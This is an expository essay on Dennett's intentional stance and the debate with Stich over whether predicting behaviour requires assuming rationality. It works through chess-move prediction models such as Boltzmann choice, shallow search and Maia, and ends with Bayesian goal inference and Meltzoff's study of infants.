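To explain his doubt, Dennett imagined a large population of poor chess players whose games contain an average of three illegal moves that neither player notices. He thought they were playing chess and sometimes breaking its rules, rather than playing a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. He argued that someone who wants to predict what they actually do should talk about their tendency to push pieces of wood around a board instead of about chess moves.

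The example shows that a common error is still an error, but an observer can still use chess terms to predict errors. "Players at this level often castle after moving the king" is a useful prediction about an illegal move, and it would be much harder to state in terms of pieces of wood. Stich's cases are also closer to bad moves than to illegal ones. A beginner who loses a queen hasn't broken a rule, and "she wanted to win but overlooked the bishop" is an ordinary description of a chess player.

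Stich preferred the soft line, which was close to his own view, but saw no need to begin with an ideal agent. He doubted that anyone knew what the ideal was. Logic and decision theory don't settle whether a frog that sees a fly should believe that there is an insect nearby, that there is food nearby, or only that something tasty will arrive if it flicks its tongue. Nor do they settle whether people should remember everything they have learned until they get evidence against it. The objection is much weaker in chess, where the rules determine which moves win even if nobody at the board can find them, so chess is an unusually favourable example for Dennett.

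Stich also rejected the idea, shared by both lines, that beliefs are only a device for predicting behaviour. Dennett had admitted that people would have to think again if some "people" turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled by radio. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before. Stich concluded that what goes on inside the head matters too.

### How far Dennett's replies succeed

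Dennett accepted that people learn from experience what mistakes to expect and use this to predict behaviour. As Stich quotes him, a chess player might say of an opponent, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." Dennett called such generalisations "loose-jointed" and thought that giving them rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design stance or the physical stance. He also insisted that these generalisations were additions to a framework that assumed rationality.

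In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his main reply to Stich, Dennett declined to define rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes his answer to what rationality is as "I don't say." Dennett did say that a rational agent need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs or be perfectly consistent.

This resolves the case of Oscar, who was not irrational by any sensible standard. He had no way to reach the equation, so nobody should have expected him to act on it. Otto's case was never a problem, because Stich and Dennett both expect people to look for an explanation other than bad reasoning.

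Dennett's approach also explains part of the lemonade seller's behaviour. If the customer points out the mistake, the boy will probably look surprised and hand over two cents. To predict this, the customer has to assume that the boy thought he had given the right change, wants to be honest and can follow a simple correction. The boy's error makes sense because most of his beliefs and actions fit together. But the customer couldn't have predicted the wrong change from this coherence, because that requires knowing that boys of this age are often bad at subtraction.

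It may not be possible to say exactly what the boy believed about the sum while he was counting out the coins. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one view, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a certain virus, and an observer can only guess at it. On the other, it is more like whether someone has style or talent. Stich needs something nearer the first view, because he holds that beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour. If the second view is right, the boy may have had no definite belief about the sum, and Dennett was right that no description of that moment is fully stable. The customer can still predict that the boy will make similar mistakes.

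The selection task is a harder problem for Dennett than any of Stich's invented cases. Slips of attention might explain a few wrong answers, but not why nearly all the students failed, why most of them made one of two mistakes, or why some defended their choice after seeing the cards. If these students count as rational, calling an agent rational rules out very little. If they don't, observers can make good predictions about agents who aren't rational on the matter at hand.

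### Does evolution make believers rational?

Dennett also had a reason for expecting living things to be rational. He imagined travellers to a distant planet who find creatures as unlike human beings as possible. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, Dennett argued, they will usually respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can then predict the creatures' behaviour by working out what they need, which information would be useful to them and what they should do with it. Dennett also claimed that a capacity for belief would have no survival value unless it was a capacity for true belief.

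Stich objected that natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce, and that false beliefs sometimes do this better than true ones. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then made them ill with radiation. After one such experience, the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats behaved as if they falsely believed that the food had poisoned them. Stich suspected that distinctively flavoured food doesn't cause most illnesses in wild rats either. If so, the rats' way of learning produces mostly false beliefs, but it could still have evolved, because avoiding harmless food does a rat much less harm than eating poison, which may kill it.

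Avoiding the food can be rational for the rats, so their behaviour doesn't show that natural selection favours irrational action. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the food caused the illness, and that a second poisoning would be as bad for the rat as missing fifty meals. If the rat ate the food again, it would gain one meal but lose the equivalent of five on average. An observer who asks what is best for the rat will correctly predict that it leaves the food alone, whether or not it has a false belief about the food. Stich's objection is therefore stronger against Dennett's claim about true beliefs than against the assumption that animals do what is good for them.

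His other objection is that a method can give the right answer most of the time without being rational. One species of toad learns after a single trial to avoid a foul-tasting millipede. But if someone rolls metal pellets past the same toad, it will keep eating them until it is full. Snapping at small moving things works well where toads live because few of those things are metal. Stich suggested that people also apply habits of thought that once served them well to situations where those habits don't work. An observer can therefore form useful expectations about behavior in familiar surroundings but has little guidance about behavior in new ones.

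Dennett could have avoided both objections by defining a rational method as one that natural selection favours, which would make evolved creatures rational by definition. But Stich pointed out that an observer would then need detailed knowledge of an animal's body, environment and history to find out what was rational for it, and the intentional stance was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

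Dennett later gave more attention to false beliefs. In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) distinguished false beliefs that result from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs, such as delusions, from those that arise while the system works normally, for example because its information is incomplete. A broken chess machine differs from a program that plays badly in a similar way. A system's evolutionary history gives a reason to start by assuming it is rational when predicting its behaviour, but the record of its mistakes can justify dropping that assumption.

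### Predicting a robot without assuming that it is rational

Datteri argues that an observer can attribute beliefs and desires to a system without assuming that it acts rationally on them, although the intentional stance combines the two. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. An observer might attribute to it a desire to recharge and a belief that the docking station is in the kitchen. These attributions alone don't predict where it will go. To predict that, the observer could assume that the robot does whatever is most rational, given its beliefs and desires. But a simple law would also work, such as that if the robot wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.

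The law happens to describe sensible behaviour, but the observer doesn't need to know this. Datteri illustrates this with a law that describes a mistake. Suppose that whenever a robot believes "if A, then B" and "B", it comes to believe "A". This is a fallacy, since even if rain makes the laundry wet, wet laundry may have been washed instead. An observer who knew that a robot reasoned this way could still predict its beliefs.

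Dennett was right that we can't predict behaviour from beliefs and goals unless something connects them to it, but his argument about stupid actions overlooks that this connection doesn't have to be rational. If an observer knows that a chess program always moves its queen when the queen is under attack, even when it could give checkmate, the observer can predict a stupid move. The program's other moves may still be evidence that its goal is to win.

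The rationality assumption has a different advantage in that it covers situations nobody has listed. Datteri describes an owner who remembers leaving a bin in front of the docking station and moves it so that the robot can recharge. The law about turning towards the right room doesn't cover bins. An observer who relies on laws would need another for obstacles, and perhaps more for closed doors and pets in the way, each making the description of the robot longer. "It does what will get it recharged" is short and applies to all these situations, although it will be wrong when the robot can't cope with a bin.

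An investigator can also assume that a system is rational without attributing beliefs or desires to it, as the psychologist John Anderson did in a method he called rational analysis. The investigator specifies the system's goal, models the environment to which it has adapted, makes a few assumptions about its computational limits and then derives the best behaviour under those conditions. If the prediction fails, the investigator revises the theory. The system may have a goal only in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm. Unlike an ideal reasoner, the system may have a small memory or incur a penalty for thinking longer.

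Datteri is concerned with research on how people understand robots. The most developed questionnaire, by Marchesi and colleagues, shows 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub, each in three photographs. Participants move a slider between two descriptions of each scene. In one scene, iCub leans towards a human opponent's cards while the human is looking away, and the descriptions are that it was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment. Someone who chooses cheating has apparently attributed a goal, but we can't tell from the answer whether they would expect iCub to wait until its opponent looked away next time. Datteri argues that the researchers have therefore studied only half of the intentional stance. The other half, expecting a system to act rationally on its goals, matters to a pedestrian who thinks that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting people but isn't sure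 that it will stop.

An experiment with infants came closer to testing both halves. In 1995 Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its destination, then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. This suggests that they expected the ball to take the shortest available route and not just to repeat its movements. "Rational" here means only taking that route, which is definite enough that the experimenters could test whether the infants expected it.

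### One blunder under four assumptions

Several philosophers have proposed weaker requirements than perfect rationality. A chess blunder shows how they differ. Black's king stands behind three pawns that haven't moved, and the queen is the only piece that protects the back row. Black uses the queen to take a pawn on the other side of the board, and White checkmates by moving a rook to the back row. Black knows the rules, is trying to win and could have said where every piece stood.

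An observer who assumed perfect rationality would have to reject part of this description. The observer might suppose that Black didn't know where the rook was, or didn't mind losing. The predictions from both explanations fail if Black groans and immediately points to the square the rook came from. The observer then has no explanation left that is consistent with perfect rationality.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed his principle of charity from an idea of his teacher W. V. Quine, who had advised translators to avoid translations that make speakers assent to obvious contradictions. Davidson applied the principle to beliefs and desires as well as words. The observer should choose an interpretation on which the other person is mostly right and consistent, by the observer's own standards. The observer can still conclude that Black made a mistake, but should prefer an interpretation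 on which the mistake is small. "Black overlooked the checkmate" is better than "Black doesn't know how rooks move", which would turn many of Black's earlier moves into mistakes too. The observer can predict that Black will continue to move rooks correctly and will understand the checkmate when someone explains it, but can't use charity to predict which position will cause the next blunder.

Richard Grandy's principle of humanity helps more with that. Grandy, another American philosopher, thought an interpretation should make the connections between a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to the observer's own. Observers should therefore expect the mistakes they would make themselves in the same position. Stich's comparison with ourselves is similar. Many players have left their back row unprotected while thinking about a capture, so they can predict that Black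 may do it again, especially when short of time. They would be much more surprised if Black failed to notice that White had just taken the queen.

These predictions depend on who is making them. A grandmaster who hasn't left a back row open for thirty years might find Black's move as puzzling as Otto's behaviour, while a beginner might not notice the mistake. The principle also works badly for machines. A chess program that looks three moves ahead won't miss a checkmate on the next move, even when there is a pawn to take. But it may fall into a trap that takes four moves, even when a human player would see the danger immediately. An observer who expected the program to make human mistakes would predict its play wrongly in both positions.

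The American philosopher Christopher Cherniak set a lower standard, which he called minimal rationality. It requires people to make only some of the inferences that are appropriate to their beliefs and desires, because their time and memory are limited. Black easily meets this standard, since one missed checkmate is no reason to deny that a player wants to win, as long as the player defends against other threats. The program meets it for the same reason, so the standard doesn't depend on how closely a system resembles the observer.

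But minimal rationality rules out hardly any individual move. It implies that Black will notice some threats, but not whether Black will notice the next back-row checkmate. Cherniak's standard is better for deciding whether a player has goals at all than for predicting what the player will do. To predict the next blunder, an observer also has to know which inferences this player tends to miss, such as those that take more than three moves or those that come up when there is a pawn to win.

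## How can an observer predict a player who misses the best move?

An observer who can't predict which move a player will choose can often rule out many of the others. In a footnote to "Real Patterns", Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. He was answering a critic who had used Proust's novels to argue that prediction isn't what matters most about people. Dennett agreed that people, including chess opponents, are interesting because they are unpredictable, but he thought their unpredictability was interesting only against a background of routine predictability. In chess, an observer can routinely predict that a sensible player will avoid a large number of the legal moves.

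### Three candidates out of thirty

Ruling out ninety percent of the legal moves leaves three if there are thirty, or two if there are twenty. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves.

If the player always chooses one of the three candidates, an observer who guesses at random among them will be right a third of the time, compared with one time in thirty when guessing among all the legal moves. Recording the player's choice then takes 1.6 bits instead of 4.9. If the player chooses one of the excluded moves one time in ten, recording the choice still takes only about 2.4 bits on average.

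Ruling out moves helps even more with planning ahead. Suppose a player wants one reply ready for each move the opponent might make over the next three turns. If the opponent has thirty legal moves each time, the player has to prepare for 27,000 lines of play, but narrowing those moves to three candidates each time leaves only 27.

But the observer can't tell from a list of candidates which of the three is most likely, or how often the player will choose something else. Someone deciding whether to set a trap needs to know how likely the opponent is to fall into it. To estimate these probabilities, the observer needs a model of how the player makes mistakes.

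### Three models of bounded play

Chess programs estimate the value of a move in pawns, so a move worth +1.0 leaves the player about as well off as an extra pawn would. They estimate because in most positions nobody can calculate far enough to find out whether a move leads to a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play from both sides. Suppose a player has three legal moves, worth +1.0, +0.8 and −5.0.

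The simplest model assumes that the player finds the best move with probability 1 − e and otherwise picks a legal move at random. Because the random pick may also be the best move, with n legal moves the best move has a probability of 1 − e + e/n, and every other move has a probability of e/n. If e is 0.1, the three moves have probabilities of about 93, 3 and 3 percent. This random-slip model might suit a player who sometimes drops a piece on the wrong square. It models bad judgement poorly because it makes the disastrous move as likely as the one that is almost as good as the best.

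The Boltzmann model makes better moves exponentially more likely:

P(move) = exp(b × value of the move) ÷ the sum of exp(b × value) over all legal moves

The parameter b measures how reliably the player picks better moves. If b is zero, every move is equally likely, and as b increases, the probability of the best move approaches 1. With b = 2, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 0.000045. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 60%, 40% and 0.0004%.

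An observer who used these figures would expect the losing move about once in 270,000 such positions, which is far too rare for most human players. Lowering b to 0.5 raises the move's probability to 2.5 percent, or about once in 39 positions. But the model then hardly distinguishes between the other two moves, which have probabilities of 51 and 46 percent, because b controls both large mistakes and choices between moves of similar value.

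In a third model, the player chooses the best move they can find within a limited search depth. Suppose the losing move captures a pawn, and the opponent's winning reply comes several moves later. A player who stops looking before that reply will think the capture is worth +2.0, better than either of the other moves, so the model predicts the blunder. An observer can also use the values the player would find at that depth, instead of the true ones, in the Boltzmann model. With b = 2, the capture then has a probability of 82 percent.

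| Model | Move worth +1.0 | Move worth +0.8 | Move worth −5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip, e = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Boltzmann, b = 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.0004% |
| Boltzmann, b = 0.5 | 51% | 46% | 2.5% |
| Shallow search | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shallow search with Boltzmann choice, b = 2 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

An observer who expects the best move sees the capture as an error, but one who knows how far ahead the player looks can predict it, much as Brown found order in the dots that Jones treated as noise. The shallow-search model still depends on the player's goal. The player takes the pawn because they want to win and think an extra pawn will help. Without assuming that the player wants to win, the observer would have no reason to expect this mistake.

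In the random-slip and Boltzmann models, the best move is always at least as likely as any other, whatever the values of e and b. Under either model, an observer who has to name a single move should therefore name the best one, as Dennett advises. The models change only how confident the observer should be in that prediction. The shallow-search model can predict a different move, so a test that counts correct predictions can distinguish it from the other two.

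### Measuring skill from the moves people choose

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used a relative of the Boltzmann model to measure players' strength from the quality of their moves. Chess organisations normally use Elo ratings, which they calculate from game results. Masters are usually rated at least 2200, and recent world champions have been rated around 2800.

The data came from over 6,000 tournament games played in three periods between 1976 and 2009. The two players in each game had almost the same rating, and ratings across the games ranged from 1600 to 2700. A chess program, Rybka 3, evaluated up to fifty moves in each position by searching 13 plies (single moves by one player) deep, which took six to eight hours of processor time per game. The model used only these values and the move the player chose, so it had no information about the pieces or the board.

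Each move received a score that depended on how much worse it was than the best move:

score = exp(−(d/s)^c)

Here d is the difference in value. The parameter s, which they called sensitivity, describes how well the player notices small differences, and a smaller s means the player notices them better. The parameter c, which they called consistency, describes how well the player avoids bad moves. If c is 1 and the observer turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each one by their total, the result is the Boltzmann model with b equal to 1/s.

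The second parameter can solve the problem with blunders. If c is less than 1, the score falls quickly for small differences and more slowly for large ones. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.6, dividing each score by the total gives the three moves in the example probabilities of about 58, 39 and 3 percent. The observer can expect an occasional blunder and still distinguish between the two good moves.

Regan and Haworth's own fits mostly put c between 0.43 and 0.55, but their calculation differed in two ways. They compressed large differences in value, because players made bigger errors when one side was well ahead. They also found that dividing each score by the total worked less well than giving a move with score y the best move's probability raised to the power 1/y. If a position has only two moves and the worse one has a score of one half, their method gives probabilities of about 62 and 38 percent,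 while dividing by the total gives 67 and 33.

The fitted parameters changed smoothly with Elo ratings, so an observer can estimate players' strength from their moves without knowing who won. Regan and Haworth also found little or no sign that ratings had inflated since the 1970s.

The model was better at describing how often players made errors than at describing individual choices. Regan and Haworth first tried to fit it by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed moves as probable as possible. This gave badly wrong forecasts of how often players found the best move and how large their errors were on average, so they switched to a method that matched the overall frequencies. If the model had described individual choices accurately, maximum likelihood should have worked with this much data.

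They also found that when Rybka gave two moves exactly the same value, players chose the one it had listed first significantly more often. Chess programs search to a depth of one ply, then two, and so on, and use the values from each round to order the moves for the next. The move listed first may therefore have looked better earlier in the search. If so, the players' choices depended partly on how good a move looked at first sight, which the final values don't show.

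### When a mistake looks good for fourteen plies

Regan later studied this possibility with Tamal Biswas. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) illustrates their work with a trap from the 2008 world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik. Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight. When the chess program Stockfish searched 9 to 14 plies ahead, it gave the capture a positive value, because Kramnik seemed to win a pawn. At 15 plies, it found that Anand could sacrifice a knight to clear the way for a pawn that Kramnik couldn't stop. Anand played the sacrifice, and Kramnik resigned.

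This is the same kind of mistake as the losing capture in the example, but on a much larger scale. A beginner might have rejected Kramnik's move immediately, because Black's queen could take the knight. Kramnik looked far enough ahead to see why that capture wasn't a problem, but missed the move's real flaw, which lay deeper. Biswas and Regan called the last depth at which such a move still looks best the "depth of satisficing". The economist Herbert Simon had coined "satisficing" for accepting a good enough option instead of continuing to search for the best.

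They tested the idea on over 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 games, with players rated from 1300 to 2800. For one group of mistakes, they compared the average value of the moves people played with the average value of the best moves at each search depth. The mistakes often looked better at shallow depths, but the best moves overtook them as the search went deeper. The depth of this crossover rose steadily with the players' ratings, from close to zero for novices to just over ten plies for the strongest players. It was lower between moves 26 and 40, when players are often short of time, than between moves 9 and 25.

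People are also less likely to find a good move when it takes a deeper search to see its value. Players rated around 2700 found the best move about 70 percent of the time when its value changed little as the search went deeper, but only about 30 percent of the time when it looked poor at first and proved good later in the search. A Boltzmann model that used only the final values would miss this difference.

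Regan came to agree with Biswas that the depth to which a player looks ahead depends mainly on the position. He had earlier tried to model players as having a habitual depth that varied at random from move to move, but the fits were unstable, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero however good the players were. Kramnik's capture looked good for six plies in a row, which may have persuaded him to stop checking. To predict such a mistake, an observer should consider how many plies a bad move would look good for, as well as how far ahead the player can usually see.

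### Weak engines and weak players

If people make mistakes because they don't look far enough ahead, a program with a limited search might predict their moves. Chess websites limit search depth to create weaker opponents. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether these opponents make the same moves as weaker humans.

The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and divided them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Each group had 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions. They left out the first ten plies (five moves by each player), which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than thirty seconds left on the clock. For each remaining position, they checked whether a program chose the same move as the human.

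Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15 plies, matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The 15-ply version was the most accurate, but accuracy did not increase steadily with depth, and the 1-ply version did better than the 5-ply version. The strongest version was generally the best predictor even of fairly weak players, although it played far better than they did.

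The result counts against the simplest shallow-search model, but not against Biswas and Regan's findings. They averaged over many mistakes. Such an average can show that weaker players' mistakes look good at shallow depths, but not which attractive mistake a player will make. Stockfish also searches far more evenly than people do. A club player might follow a series of captures for eight plies on one side of the board and overlook a threat on the next move on the other side, so no single search depth describes that player.

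McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, a neural-network program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its strongest version matched up to 46 percent of human moves. But no version was much better at predicting players of one level than another. One matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The researchers built their own program, Maia, with the same kind of network as Leela, but trained it on human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating group, to predict the next human move instead of the best one. Maia correctly predicted between 46 and 53 percent of moves, so its worst result was about as good as Leela's best. Each version was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from. For example, the version trained on players rated 1100 did best on players rated 1200, predicting 50.8 percent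 of their moves.

Maia also matched more of the players' blunders than Leela did, although all the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. The researchers trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that reduced the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Half the positions in the test led to blunders, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The network was right 67.7 percent of the time when it had only the board, and 71.7 percent when it also had the players' ratings and the time on their clocks.

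Letting Maia look ahead with a small amount of search reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search moved its choices towards better moves that people tend to miss. Giving it the previous twelve plies improved its accuracy by about 3 points.

### Inferring how far a player looked

Search can improve predictions if the observer also estimates how much the player searched. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas argue in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) that the Boltzmann model leaves out how hard it is to find a good move. The model gives two moves of equal value the same probability, even if one is obvious and the other takes an hour to find. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues had made a similar criticism in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020).

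When an observer doesn't know how much computation a player used, the method that Jacob and colleagues propose averages the predictions for several possible amounts, or "budgets", weighted by how likely each one is. In the example with the losing capture, suppose there is an even chance that the player looked far enough to see the danger. The observer applies the Boltzmann model with b = 2 to the true values if the player saw the danger, and to the shallow values if not. Averaging the two predictions gives the moves probabilities of about 35, 24 and 41 percent.

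The observer can then infer something about the budget from the player's choice. If the player takes the pawn, they almost certainly stopped too soon, because a player who saw the danger would hardly ever take it. If the player chooses the best move, the chance that they missed the danger falls from 50 percent to about 16 percent. After enough moves, the observer can estimate how far ahead this player usually looks.

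Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on artificial agents that searched a maze for an exit, looking between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44 percent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's estimates of b were about the same for the agent that looked 1 step ahead and the agent that looked 20. But the researchers had programmed the agents to behave as their method assumed, so these results show only that the method works when its assumption is true.

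In a harder test, on human chess, the researchers trained a network on about 6 million moves to imitate human play, then added a search and estimated players' search budgets from another 75,000 moves. The network alone predicted 42.06 percent of moves. Adding the same amount of search for every player raised this to 43.64 percent. The best earlier method, which adjusts how closely the search follows the network's first guesses, reached 43.77 percent when the researchers fitted it to players' ratings. Estimating search budgets by rating gave 44.17 percent, which is four more correct predictions per thousand moves than the earlier method.

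This is a very small improvement, but the estimated budgets made sense. They were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. The researchers hadn't built into the method any assumption that experts look further ahead or that people search less when they are in a hurry. A purely statistical predictor might have been just as accurate without explaining the players' mistakes.

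Search improved these predictions but made Maia's worse, possibly because the two studies used different forms of search. Jacob and colleagues' method kept the final choice close to the network's predictions of human moves. Their network had also been trained on far fewer games than Maia, so it had more room for improvement.

### The best predictors of 2025 and 2026

Later programs have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate versions with one network that takes the players' ratings into account. Allie, published in 2025, reads the moves of a game in order, as a language model reads words. The most accurate predictor so far appears to be Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues described in May 2026. They compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. As in the original Maia study, the test left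 out the openings and moves made in severe time pressure.

| Program | Human moves predicted | Uses previous moves | Searches ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes | No |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No | No |
| Maia | 51.6% | No | No |

Maia-3 predicts a player's move from the current position, the previous seven positions and both players' ratings. The earlier positions improved its accuracy substantially, but adding more didn't help. Monroe and colleagues suggest that previous moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. Regan and Haworth's model couldn't use such information because it treated every choice as independent of the one before.

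*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) counted which moves tended to follow short sequences of earlier moves, separately for players of different levels. Its accuracy was up to 39.1 percent higher than its benchmark's, but fell in the middle of the game, especially for novices and experts. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) improved on its baseline, Maia, by 25 percent, according to its full title. Each gain is over the study's own benchmark, so the results don't show whether either method would beat Maia-3 on the same positions.

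*Maia-2* points out that the highest possible accuracy is far below 100 percent, because even the same person doesn't always make the same move in the same position. If a player chose among the three moves in the example with probabilities of 60, 40 and almost zero percent, an observer who knew those probabilities exactly would still be right only 60 percent of the time. The best predictor available is right 57 percent of the time, but nobody knows the limit for human chess, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 43 percent a better program could predict.

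Counting correct predictions also gives an observer no credit for a good second choice. An observer who gave the player's move a probability of 40 percent did much better than one who had ruled it out, but both score zero if they named another move. The Maia-2 paper therefore also reports perplexity, which is lower when a program gives a higher probability to the moves people actually make. Perplexity is closer to Dennett's way of judging a pattern, because a program with lower perplexity would need fewer bits to record a game.

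### Does the network take the intentional stance?

Maia-3 can predict a player's move without anyone first asking what the player wants. One view is that it has only learned regularities, since its training rewarded it for predicting the human's move, regardless of how it did so. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* likewise notes that the original Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind people's decisions. Working out the consequences of a move is a large part of taking the intentional stance, and Maia predicted moves less accurately when it worked out their consequences.

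The program that counts sequences of moves is the clearest case, because it can predict a move just from how often that move has followed another. Someone might likewise predict the next word of a familiar phrase without understanding it. On this view, Maia-3 does the same with a much larger and more flexible set of regularities. Its success would then be evidence that people can predict chess moves without thinking about goals, as long as they have millions of games to learn from.

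The other view is that the network had to learn something about the players' goals to find these regularities. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so it has to recognise what a new position has in common with old ones and can't simply look up what people did last time. When Monroe and colleagues examined the network, they found internal features that corresponded to forks and pins. A fork attacks two pieces at once, and it matters because the opponent wants to keep both and can usually save only one. The network also learned to predict who would win the game. It may therefore represent much of what a human observer would use to work out a good move, even if nobody programmed it to reason about what players want.

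There is also evidence that a network can look ahead without a separate search. Monroe and colleagues cite a study that found signs of learned planning in one of Leela's networks. But Leela's networks learn to win games, so the study doesn't show that a network trained to predict human moves also looks ahead.

Dennett's account is compatible with both views. He thought a system could follow a rule of thought without containing a statement of it, so the absence of an explicit goal in the network doesn't show which view is right. Even if the network has learned only regularities, the players' goals may explain why those regularities exist. For example, people often recapture after losing a piece because they want to win. An observer who knows this can predict recaptures without counting how often they happen, though a program can also learn their frequency without learning the reason for them.

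More accurate predictions on ordinary games won't decide between the two views, because nearly everyone in those games is trying to win. A better test would change the goal. For example, a player might need only a draw to win a tournament, or might be trying to lose to a child without making it obvious. A human observer who learns this can immediately expect different moves, including ones they have never seen that player make. Maia-3 has no direct way to use this information, because its inputs describe only the recent positions and the players' strength. It might adjust if the player's earlier moves revealed the new goal and it had learned from similar games. Users can have it predict how a weaker player would move in the same position, but they can't specify a different goal.

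## Can a goal be recovered from failed or mistaken actions?

An observer who knows what a player wants can try to predict the player's moves. Often, though, the observer sees the moves first and has to work out which goals would best explain them, which is called goal inference. For example, a parent may be trying to lose to a child but won't admit it. Mistakes make goal inference harder, because a terrible move could be a blunder by someone who wants to win or a deliberate choice by someone who wants to lose.

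### Does this player want to win or to lose?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal once the observer has seen some moves:

P(goal | moves) = P(moves | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(moves)

P(goal) is the probability that the observer gave the goal before seeing any moves. P(moves | goal) is the probability that a player with that goal would make those moves, and to estimate it the observer needs a model of how players choose and how they go wrong. P(moves) is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares two of them:

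odds after the moves = odds before × P(moves | wants to win) ÷ P(moves | wants to lose)

Suppose that every position has thirty legal moves, of which one is best for winning and a different one is best for losing. The observer expects the player to make the best move for their goal 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent is spread evenly over the remaining 29 moves, so each has a probability of about 0.7 percent. If the player makes the best move for winning, the observer divides 0.8 by 0.2/29 and finds that the move favours "wants to win" over "wants to lose" by 116 to 1.

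Suppose the observer watches ten moves and starts with even odds. Seven moves are best for winning, two are best for neither goal, and one is best for losing. The two that are best for neither are equally likely errors under either goal, so they leave the odds unchanged. The losing move cancels one of the seven winning moves, leaving six, so the final odds are 116⁶, or about 2.4 trillion, to 1 in favour of "wants to win". An observer who started at a million to 1 against winning would still end at about 2.4 million to 1 in favour of it.

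If the observer assumes the agent never makes errors, the first move that is best for neither goal has zero probability under both. The observer must then reject both goals, however many good moves the agent made before.

The exact error rate an observer assumes matters much less than allowing for some error. An observer who expected errors half the time would multiply the odds by 29 for each winning move instead of 116, and would still end with odds of about 595 million to 1 in favour of winning as the goal. The moves favour that goal at any expected error rate below 29 in 30, the rate for a player who picks moves at random.

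These odds are too high for real chess because they treat each error as independent of the others. A player who misjudges a trap may make three moves in a row that walk into it. If all three are the best moves for losing, the calculation multiplies three factors of 116 and favours "wants to lose" by about 1.6 million to 1. But if the first mistake made the other two almost inevitable, those two add little evidence, and the odds should stay near a hundred to one. Good moves can also be overcounted. A parent who is hiding the wish to lose will still make the obvious recaptures, so those moves are weak evidence of which goal the parent has.

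The odds also compare only the goals the observer thought of. Some goals predict the same moves in every position, so no record of play can distinguish between them.

### Children who saw only failures

People can infer goals from failure at a very early age. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-old children could work out what an adult was trying to do if the adult never managed to do it. He used five objects made for the study, so the children could not have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Another was a box with a buzzer that sounded when someone pushed a button with a stick. The goals with the other three were to hang a loop on a prong, lower a string of beads into a cylinder, and fit a plastic square with a hole in it over a peg.

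Meltzoff divided forty children into four groups of ten. The first group watched the adult complete each action three times. The second group watched the adult try each action three times and fail in a different way each time. The stick, for example, came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The adult showed no disappointment and said nothing about the task. The other two groups were controls. One received the objects without a demonstration. The other first watched the adult handle the objects for as long as in the demonstrations, without performing or attempting the actions. Every child then had twenty seconds with each object.

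The children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five actions, and those who had seen successes completed 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The control groups averaged 1.2 and 1.0. The children who had seen failures took about five seconds on average to reach the result, compared with four for those who had seen successes, so they didn't reach it by fumbling. They could also have copied the failures, since nine out of ten children in the group that watched the adult merely handle the objects copied at least one of the adult's pointless movements.

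Under Bayes' rule, the varied failures are evidence that the adult wanted to press the button. All three attempts were near misses for that goal, although the stick never touched the button. If the adult had wanted to tap the box to the left of the button, two of the three would have missed by a wide margin.

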